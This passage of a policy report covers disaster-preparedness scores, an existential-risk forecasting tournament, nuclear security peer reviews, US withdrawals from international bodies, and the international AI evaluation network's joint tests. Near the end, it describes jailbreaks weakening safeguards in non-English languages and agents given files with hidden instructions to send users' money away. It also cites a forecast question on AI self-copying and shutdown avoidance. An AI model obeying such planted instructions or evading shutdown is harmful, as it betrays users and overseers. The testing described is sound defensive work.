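Stoto and colleagues also doubt that a single death total can represent a country's performance. A government might contain the virus in 2020 but vaccinate people too slowly in 2021, protect the rich better than the poor, or keep deaths low by closing schools for longer than necessary. Comparing countries' final totals hides these differences. Because the systems are so complicated, Stoto and colleagues would rather study in detail how particular responses succeeded or failed.

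They acknowledge that the scores mostly leave out leadership and trust, but add that countries "cannot hold one another accountable" for having good leaders or trustworthy institutions. An outside team can tell a health minister to hire more laboratory staff, but few governments would invite one to assess the prime minister's leadership.

Their defence is partly convincing. According to media reports that Rose and colleagues cite, New Zealand's government chose a strategy that avoided straining the weak parts of its health system. That is a sensible use of an assessment, and it would not show up as a link between higher scores and fewer deaths. But calling a capacity necessary implies that it improves outcomes. If countries with emergency operations centres never do better than similar countries without them, a donor has no reason to pay for one. Anyone who uses the scores to choose priorities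 still needs evidence that closing each gap helps.

A network could use the scores to decide what to ask a government, but it would be unwise to treat the highest-scoring countries as models for others. In 2019 those models would have been the United States and Britain, which both went on to have far more Covid-19 deaths per person than South Korea or New Zealand.

### Asking experts and skilled forecasters about catastrophe

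A government could not use even accurate preparedness scores to decide which disaster to prepare for. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, tried to improve judgements about this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 experts, most of them specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting the answers to questions that are settled within a couple of years, mostly about politics and economics.

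Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions, first in teams of only experts or only superforecasters and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

In 2022, the organisers could not pay participants for being right about 2100, so for distant questions they asked them to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, encourages people to think about why others might disagree, but it also rewards knowing the other participants. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and many of them already knew each other.

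The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The median forecasts for 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) and Hadshar report, were far apart:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
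| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI figures in the expert column come only from the AI specialists. The two groups disagreed least about nuclear war. Participants who gave a high figure for one danger tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected both a general sense of how fragile the world is and knowledge of each subject.

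Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if people were weighing the evidence neutrally, but easier to explain if they look for support for what they already believe, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

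Who took part also affected the answers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives unusual priority to existential risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been more worried than their colleagues, so their median forecast is not a reliable measure of opinion in their professions.

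The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, rather than a percentage. Experts and superforecasters are used to probabilities and would probably vary less, but the organisers did not test this. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that researchers do not yet know how to obtain reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. The same difficulty applies to Toby Ord's figure of one in six and to the lowest band of a national risk grid.

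The groups agreed more closely on how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters ranked AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only when they had to allocate $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. Officials could therefore have agreed on where to assign the next researcher without agreeing on whether the danger was 3% or 0.38%.

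### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about nearer events, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. In its review of them, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) shows that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

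| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some climate technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually were. A government that corrected for the AI errors by assuming that all technology would arrive earlier than forecast would have made the climate errors worse.

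Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change. Such rules work well for slow trends and unlikely events that do not occur, which many of the questions concerned. They are much less useful for predicting the sudden breaks that worry people who study extreme risks.

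Taking the median of everyone's forecasts worked much better than relying on individuals, though it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The improvement over individuals was about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average member of the group and someone more accurate than 84% of it. This supports pooling judgements from many countries, provided people record their own views before hearing anyone else's.

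Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-term risks such as extinction, so a government cannot use accuracy on questions about 2024 to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

Other checks on AI forecasts have given similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in the first year. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The review recommends regular tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters get feedback while it can still help them.

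The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, the testing group METR had measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

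Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Four months of argument in 2022 had not done this, but events apparently did. If so, a network would do better to return to the same questions every few months than to hold one long debate and publish the result.

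### Whether foresight improves government decisions

An accurate forecast is useful only if someone acts on it, and there is much less evidence on whether people act on forecasts than on whether forecasts are accurate. No study seems to compare the decisions of governments that have foresight units with those of similar governments that do not. The OECD's finding that risk assessments seldom guide investment suggests that many warnings go unused.

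Karger's best example of useful forecasting is the weather. Meteorologists have saved many lives by warning of hurricanes, but they make forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right. He thinks there is less evidence so far that panels of forecasters help with political decisions. Part of the problem is that a minister can't easily defend a decision by citing a number from a group of strangers. An analyst's account of how a crisis might unfold is easier to question and explain, even if it is less accurate.

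The most encouraging statistics come from companies. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum compared large firms' foresight practices in 2008 with their performance in 2015. The firms whose practices best matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average. However, well-run firms may be good at both foresight and making money. A government preparing for a rare catastrophe also has no equivalent of yearly profit by which to measure its success.

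British health officials rehearsed for roughly the kind of disease that Covid-19 turned out to be, but this did not lead the government to plan for a large outbreak of one. In February 2016 they practised for an outbreak of MERS, also a coronavirus, in an exercise called Alice, which raised questions about protective equipment, contact tracing and quarantine. In the national risk register published the following year, the government still estimated that a new infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths.

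In South Korea, infectious disease specialists met on 17 December 2019 to work through an imaginary case in which a family returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the exercise had helped them prepare a method of testing for an unknown coronavirus, which they used weeks later. South Korea had also reformed its disease control after MERS in 2015, and its officials had the authority and staff to act, so the exercise alone does not explain its response. Rose and colleagues found that countries with earlier experience of SARS or MERS had significantly fewer excess deaths for the first 300 days of their epidemics. The advantage had faded by day 500, by which time other countries had gained their own experience.

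These two cases fit the view that foresight helps officials who are ready to act on it, but they were chosen because their outcomes are known. To learn more, a government could record each warning it receives, the decision that followed and the reason for any rejection. After several years, auditors could compare the warnings that changed a budget or plan with those that did not. A network could collect such records from many countries, though few ministers would want to publish the warnings they ignored.

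### Testing judgement about events without precedent

The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament will come in 2030. It will show whether people who forecast well over two years also do so over eight, but it will not settle who is right about extinction. Suppose one group says that a disaster has a 6% chance of happening this century and another says 1%. If it does not happen, both can claim to have been right. Observers would need about 50 independent dangers of this kind before the absence of any disaster counted strongly against the 6% view:

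0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%, whereas 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

Forecasters can observe only one history, and nobody would be left to check their forecasts after an extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and near-term events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find.

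The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Learning the answer to the best question they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

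One of those questions was whether independent testers would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate about tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. Asking people to name in advance the evidence that would change their estimate is still worthwhile, because sceptics who have done so will find that evidence harder to dismiss when it appears.

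The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The worried participants saw a 40% chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly terrible outcome within 1,000 years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. They disagreed largely about how soon the danger would come. A government could reasonably support precautions that take decades to develop without knowing which group is right about this century.

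Preparation for an unfamiliar event is easier to test than a forecast of its probability, because organisers can simulate the event. Smaller outbreaks already provide some data. Under a standard called 7-1-7, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more day and complete its first response within another seven. In a study of 41 outbreaks in five countries, about a quarter met all three targets. These times measure what people did rather than what they have in place, which is mostly what a preparedness index records, but the data come from diseases that countries already know.

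To test whether preparedness scores predict how countries respond to unprecedented events, a network could run unannounced exercises based on a threat that no member has planned for. Organisers would write the scenario in secret and agree beforehand on how to judge the response. Outside observers who had not seen the preparedness scores would then grade each country on how quickly its officials noticed the problem, shared information and changed their plans. If the scores correlated with these grades as strongly as they did with mortality in Ledesma and colleagues' main analysis, about 50 countries would be enough to detect the link by the usual statistical standards.

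## Whether members can share secrets, work with rivals and survive a departure

An unannounced exercise in front of foreign observers would show them where a country is weakest. Governments have most reason to fear this in nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage, because a list of the gaps in a plant's fences and alarms would help a thief. Yet governments have let foreign experts review their nuclear security since the mid-1990s, so secrecy does not rule out a network altogether.

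### How foreign experts review secret arrangements

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the reviews through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service and sends a team only when a government invites one. An IAEA information sheet describes a preparatory visit of two to five days, then a mission of 10 days to two weeks by a leader and at least three other specialists. A mission can cover the national system, a nuclear facility, transport, radioactive sources and computer security, and teams also visit sites. Nuclear Engineering International reports that on one mission to the United States, nine experts spent 11 days reviewing the country's rules and inspections, and went to a reactor facility at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

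The IAEA limits who can read the details of its advisory missions. According to its brochure *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, the host receives a confidential report about two months after a mission, and the public gets a press release. Since 2016 the agency has also kept a database of good practices that its teams have seen, but it shares an example only if the host agrees.

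The database therefore spreads hosts' successes but not their faults. If three countries buy the same defective motion sensor, each has to discover the defect for itself unless someone at the agency notices the pattern and warns the others in general terms. Neighbouring countries also can't tell whether a host has fixed its faults, even though uranium stolen there could end up in one of their cities.

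The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a non-governmental body in Vienna, avoids the problem by sharing methods that don't depend on any one site's secrets. For example, a guide can explain how to vet staff without describing a particular plant's guards. The institute also holds workshops, certifies security professionals and gives operators tools to assess their own programmes. WINS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 10,000 individual members in more than 160 countries, including plant operators, regulators and academics. The membership figures show wide demand, but not whether a plant with certified staff is harder to rob.

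Supporters of secret reviews argue that confidentiality makes staff more candid, while supporters of publication argue that it puts pressure on the host to fix faults. The share of all faults that a review removes is the share that reviewers learn about multiplied by the share of those that the host then fixes. If staff reveal 80% of the faults in confidence and managers fix half of them, the review removes 40%. If publication cut the first figure to 50% but raised the second to 90%, the review would remove 45%. Nobody has measured either figure for nuclear security, so both sides rely on anecdotes.

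The best-known anecdote in favour of publicity involves faults that no sensible official would have published before a break-in exposed them. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, the site in Tennessee where the United States stores uranium for its weapons. Within weeks the Energy Department's inspector general published an account of broken cameras and guards who had grown used to false alarms. Congress held hearings, and the security contractor lost its contract.

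A better arrangement would give the report to someone with the clearance to read it and the power to act on it. The Stanley Foundation's *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (2016) recommended something close to this, linking the agency's missions to national regulators' checks on whether operators comply with their licences, with the industry taking part. The American insurers who read INPO's evaluations play a similar role, and WANO's ratings put some pressure on a chief executive while remaining confidential.

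Governments could also publish how many recommendations they have received and how many remain open after two years, without describing any of them. A small team with clearances from several countries could read the secret figures in national risk assessments and report publicly only on whether the method was sound. Either approach would give outsiders something to ask about. However, a government could still reduce its count of open recommendations by rejecting the hardest ones.

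### Small groups of allies and meetings that include rivals

Allies can share more because they often have agreements on handling one another's secrets. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already exchange intelligence daily. A club of such countries could compare estimates about an engineered pandemic, including ones that none of them would show to Russia. But it would exclude countries where a disaster may begin. The AI evaluation network, for example, has no Chinese member. A universal body includes those countries but is limited to what all its members will accept and are willing to disclose.

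The Nuclear Security Summits were a compromise between the two. President Barack Obama invited about 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan but not North Korea or Iran. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Everyone had to agree on the final statement, so it was cautious. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, the organisers got around this by letting each country make its own promise, or "house gift", such as returning weapons-usable uranium to its supplier. The country then had to report on its progress at the next summit. Groups of countries could also make joint promises, or "gift baskets", without waiting for the rest.

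This method suited a group that included rivals. Russia could not veto a Ukrainian promise, and a country could show that uranium had left a site without revealing how the site was guarded. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left the country in March 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) counted more than 260 national promises at the first three Nuclear Security Summits and reported that governments had kept over three quarters of them. The organisers' page, *About NSS*, adds that countries had improved security at 32 buildings holding weapons-usable material and installed radiation detectors at 328 border crossings, airports and seaports. One of the main achievements, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, was a treaty amendment that obliges countries to protect civilian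 nuclear material. Governments had adopted it in 2005, but it took effect only in May 2016, after enough of them had ratified it.

Governments reported on promises they had chosen themselves, and some surely promised things they already planned to do. The removal of uranium is stronger evidence, because other countries received the shipments. A president who has to face 50 other leaders in two years also has a reason to push a slow ministry. This is a serious point against critics of voluntary networks, but it depended on heads of government taking part, and their time is scarce. An annual meeting of risk officials would not create the same pressure.

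Russia, which has the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium, stayed away from the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. Leaders and representatives of 52 other countries still attended and, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit*, produced 13 joint promises and action plans for five existing international bodies. But Russia's absence left them with no influence over the largest stockpile.

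The summits had no permanent staff, and the 2016 summit was the last. The European Leadership Network's *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger* found that the five action plans largely restated earlier ones. It was more hopeful about a contact group whose 29 founding countries agreed to meet at least once a year. The group's founding statement, in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2016), tasks it with watching for new trends and checking on old promises, and allows it to recommend another summit. Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, expected the methods of voluntary promises and progress reports to last, but thought leaders might have to return to the subject. The summits had the weakness of what Provan and Kenis would recognise as a network that relies on a lead member, because Obama had made the subject a priority and the next president did not have to.

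### The American and Russian weapons laboratories

Rivals have also shared much more sensitive work. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured underground explosions at each other's nuclear test sites to compare ways of verifying a 150-kiloton limit. When the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, its weapons complex held thousands of warheads and enough material for tens of thousands more, and many of the people guarding it were not being paid. In February 1992 the directors of the main Russian and American weapons laboratories visited one another's sites, including two formerly secret Russian cities. CISAC's *Nuclear cooperation essential*, by Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory at the time of the visits, describes them as the start of more than two decades of joint work.

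The scientists began with unclassified physics. In an article on these collaborations, Lindemuth argues that this work prepared the way for the more delicate task of controlling nuclear material. The order matters for other networks because each side could judge the other's competence and reliability before letting foreigners near a storage building, and neither had to explain how its weapons worked. Both sides also wanted to prevent warheads from being stolen.

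Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian complex came true. He reports that there was no serious nuclear accident, very little material went missing, few weapons secrets leaked, and nobody stole or sold a weapon. Hecker helped lead the programme and has an interest in its reputation. The results cannot all be due to trust between scientists. Russian guards and scientists had their own reasons to keep the material safe, Russia's economy recovered after 1999, and American money paid for many of the locks, fences and detectors. Still, a close working relationship probably made it easier to spend that money in the right places.

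How long the cooperation lasted depended on relations between the US and Russian governments. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Energy Department slowed several joint projects, and late that year Moscow refused further American help with securing its stockpiles, according to the Pulitzer Center. In the autumn of 2016, Russia suspended an agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium and ended two others, on research reactors and on scientific research (Hecker, 2016). Lindemuth describes an earlier source of resentment, that the United States had turned down Russian proposals and failed to keep promises.

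Two decades of personal friendships did not protect the work from an unrelated dispute. A partnership between two countries ends when either one leaves, whereas the 2016 summit could go ahead without Russia. Adding countries makes a network less likely to collapse, but it also increases the number of people who could leak a secret. To balance resilience and secrecy, a wide membership could exchange methods while pairs or small groups of members share sensitive details under separate agreements.

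### The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization

The United States gave WHO a year's notice in January 2025 and regards itself as having left on 22 January 2026. In its *Fact Sheet*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) attributes the withdrawal to WHO's "profound failures" in handling Covid-19, its refusal to reform, and its lack of accountability, transparency and independence. HHS also objects that Americans paid a disproportionate share, averaging about $111 million in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions a year. WHO replied that the decision was regrettable and made both the United States and the world less safe, and it rejected the charge that it had compromised its independence.

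The government ended all funding, recalled its staff and contractors from WHO's offices, and stopped taking part officially in committees and technical working groups. Hundreds of joint activities stopped or went on hold. Losing those colleagues may matter as much to a warning network as losing the money.

WHO's members have not accepted that the United States has left. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current year. The United States still owes about $280 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026). In May 2026 a committee of member states agreed to suspend American voting rights a year later if the debt was still unpaid. WHO has left departures unresolved before. It treated seven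 Soviet-bloc countries that announced their departure in 1949 and 1950 as inactive members, and they later returned after paying a fraction of what they owed.

The United States had provided 18% of WHO's funding, according to The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025). WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose 2,371 posts, nearly a quarter of its workforce. The cut of about $1.1 billion is slightly less than the United States would have paid over two years at its earlier rate. WHO's headquarters does much of the joint work that no single country would pay for. The Center for Global Development found that headquarters took the deepest budget cuts, of 16%, although the Center's researchers had wanted WHO to strengthen headquarters and do less in individual countries.

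Other governments replaced some of the money by approving a 20% rise in membership dues in May 2025 (WHO, 2025). China now pays the most in dues, but its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). The United States had given five times as much voluntarily as it owed in dues, so higher dues from other members can't quickly replace its contributions.

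The warning system kept working. WHO declared the Ebola emergency in Congo and Uganda less than four months after the American exit, and did so faster than it had for Covid-19. The response has gone much worse, and International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026) reported in November that cases had more than doubled in three months. WHO's losses do not explain all of this, because donors also cut the aid they gave directly to countries. WHO's director-general told its board that those cuts had severely disrupted health services, according to UN News (2026).

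### The climate panel and the other bodies

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 organisations, 31 of them in the United Nations system. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), calls membership "contrary to the interests of the United States". In a statement quoted in Net Zero Investor's *Trump withdraws US membership of IPCC, UNFCCC*, the administration described the bodies as "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run", captured by opposing interests, or a threat to sovereignty.

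The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The next day, IPCC officials replied that participation was voluntary and open to all UN members "with or without a formal announcement". A later American government could therefore return just by sending a delegation. The panel continues to write its reports, but for now no American officials help negotiate the summaries.

The panel had financial trouble before the announcement. It spent more than it received in 2024, and IPCC (2026) reports that it received 3.8 million Swiss francs in contributions and spent 6.9 million in 2025. Some of its other supporters pay irregularly. According to IPCC (2025), the European Union gave 3.1 million francs in 2023 and about 40,000 in 2024. China had given about 285,000 francs in total since 1989, less than Germany gave in 2024 alone.

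The secretariat started 2026 with 14.7 million francs and calculated how long the money would last if contributions stayed at the 2025 level. Its figures give these balances, in millions of francs:

| End of year | Normal spending | Significant cuts | Severe cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 2027 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| 2028 | −0.1 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 2029 | −3.0 | 3.7 | 12.5 |

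With normal spending, the panel would run out of money before finishing its current round of reports in 2029. Severe cuts would prevent this, but every meeting from 2027 would have to be online, and nobody would edit or translate the reports. The secretariat also wants to keep 5 million francs in reserve for an orderly closure, so moderate cuts would not be enough in the long run.

Other countries have taken over some American work. In 2025 the US space agency NASA stopped paying the staff who supported the panel's group on limiting climate change. The panel then budgeted about 900,000 francs for a support unit in Malaysia, using earlier American contributions and money from Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden.

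In spring 2026 the panel's chair, Jim Skea, said he had no "existential angst" about money, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. By December he was calling the situation "existential", Carbon Brief reports. Contributions had been slow to arrive, but the immediate danger came from the deadlock over the 2027 budget. The United States had left by then, so the remaining countries were responsible for the deadlock.

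Trump's order also covered the panel on biodiversity, a forum on cybersecurity skills and the Helsinki-based European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats. The Centre's other members are all European or NATO countries, so limiting a network to allies evidently does not guarantee that they will stay. The order also covered the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which dates from the same period as the laboratory partnerships and was meant to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

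The UN climate convention was also on the list, but Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of the American businessman Michael Bloomberg, had pledged in 2025 to cover the American contribution to the convention's budget. By the end of August 2026 the charity had also given $12.05 million of the $37 million in voluntary contributions recorded in UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). That is about a third of the total, and a foundation can withdraw its support more easily than a government can.

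### Why some bodies kept going

Spreading the funding among many members helps, but the size of the largest share matters more than the number of donors. WHO has 194 members by the American government's count, and it still had to cut nearly a quarter of its staff when one of them stopped paying. A simple rule would be to hold enough cash to replace the largest donor for one budget period. At the rates HHS gives, WHO would have needed about $1.4 billion. A small network of risk officials could meet the rule with much less money, or could cap any member's share at, say, 10%.

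A permanent secretariat also helps. After the last nuclear summit, the International Atomic Energy Agency still had staff to run missions and hold conferences, while the contact group depended on governments' continued interest. But the climate panel's secretariat nearly had to stop work because members hadn't approved a new budget, even though it had millions of francs in the bank. Members could prevent this by agreeing in advance that last year's budget continues until they approve a new one.

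It is less clear whether doing work that members need every day protects a body. Trump's order left out the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check other countries' nuclear programmes for the United States and everyone else. That fits the theory, although the administration may have had other reasons. WHO fits it badly, since countries use its alerts all the time and the United States still left, perhaps because WHO publishes many of its alerts and a country that leaves can still read them. A service gives members a reason to stay only if they would lose it by leaving. This is a difficulty for a network on extreme risks, because withholding a warning from a former member could endanger everyone.

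The order of January 2026 offers an unusually good chance to test these explanations, because it affected many bodies on the same day. Researchers could study the 35 organisations outside the UN system, most of which have separate budgets. They could record each one's dependence on American money, its reserves, its permanent staff and how often officials used its services before 2026, then check in 2028 whether it had completed its planned work. Thirty-five organisations would probably be enough to detect a large difference, such as 85% of the less dependent half completing their work against 40% of the more dependent half, but too few to detect a much smaller one. The researchers would also have to record any new donors, since a body may survive because someone else valued its work enough to pay for it.

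## How these models are being tried on artificial intelligence

The United States has stayed in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI and compare their methods. In February 2026, five weeks after President Trump ordered withdrawals from 66 other organisations, an American agency was still publicising the network's work. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

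China and India are the most important countries that do not belong to the network. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models, but nobody at the network's meetings can say how Chinese officials test them. India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, and the network's members planned to meet there.

### Why the network dropped the word "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a stronger focus on the science of measurement, which it says has to keep pace with the technology. It adds that people will adopt AI only if they trust it.

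The US standards agency, NIST, describes American participation in more national terms. Its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also credits the network's founding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which in November 2024 was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

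Neither government's account mentions catastrophes. The neutral name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, which matters because most of the leading AI companies are American. But a member that wants the network to study extreme risks now has to argue for putting them on the agenda.

### What the joint tests found

Members have run three joint tests, mainly to compare methods and only secondarily to judge the models.

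| | November 2024 | February 2025 | Results in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Several, unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one part of the test | 10 | 9, in one part of the test |
| Subjects | School maths, reading, exam questions | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to trickery | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking |

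The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a test in which American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same school maths problems to Llama, a model anyone can download. Singapore first recorded 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, so the model appeared to make nearly three times as many mistakes in Singapore. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that their software differed in how it picked out the final answer and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

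On a test of reading comprehension, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. They scored it by combining precision (*P*), the share of the words in its answer that belong to the expected answer, with recall (*R*), the share of the expected answer's words that it supplied:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If the expected answer is "1947" and the model replies "in early 1947", the reply has a precision of one third and a recall of 1, so it scores 50% even though it is correct. A tester who had told the model to use as few words as possible might have recorded 100%. The American institute, which spent extra time refining its instructions and had the model reason step by step, measured 82.7%, against 77.5% in Singapore and 73.3% in Britain. If the law had required a score of 80%, the model would have passed only in the American test.

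The United States is not among the nine participants listed for either of the later tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, which Singapore led. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked whether the models' safeguards held in each language. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. In languages including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then gave part of the instructions anyway, which a tester who counted every warning as a refusal would have missed.

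The third test covered AI agents, which use tools such as e-mail to carry out tasks with little supervision. Members published the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of private information. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the user made a careless request, such as asking the agent to post a set of tweets when one of them contained a password.

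The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The highest rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with up to 99% in the earlier test of conversations. Under the rules that Seah and colleagues set out, an agent could fail by causing harm, but also by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. A low pass rate can therefore reflect dangerous behaviour or incompetence, which call for different remedies.

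Two other AI models graded the agents and disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of the tasks. In most languages they were too lenient. If human graders would pass an agent on 40 of 100 tasks, and an AI judge also passed it on 23 that they would fail, the agent's pass rate would appear to be 63% instead of 40%. In practice some errors would cancel out, but a government that relied on the AI's grades alone could still be badly misled.

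Institutes from Britain, Australia and the European Union also tested two models on hacking puzzles. The models ran into faults in the test software on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do. Doubling the amount of text they could process in one attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. The institutes warned that more capable models might benefit more from the higher limit.

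The first test is the best evidence that the network is useful. An institute working alone could easily have published the wrong maths score, because nothing in its own results would have looked odd. Three institutes found the fault by comparing code, much as teams that calculate asteroid orbits check one another's work.

### What the members agree on, and their first guide

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, most of them hard to dispute. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state the uncertainty in their results, and consider different languages.

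Members left five questions open:

- whether a test should start from a risk model, which is an explanation of how the ability being measured could cause real harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- how much to publish when the details might help someone misuse a model
- how closely evaluators should follow a standard report template
- how to test a whole system, including the tools around a model

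The lack of agreement on risk models matters most for extreme risks. A minister can learn little from an AI model's high score on biology questions unless someone has worked out which step in building a weapon the AI model would make easier.

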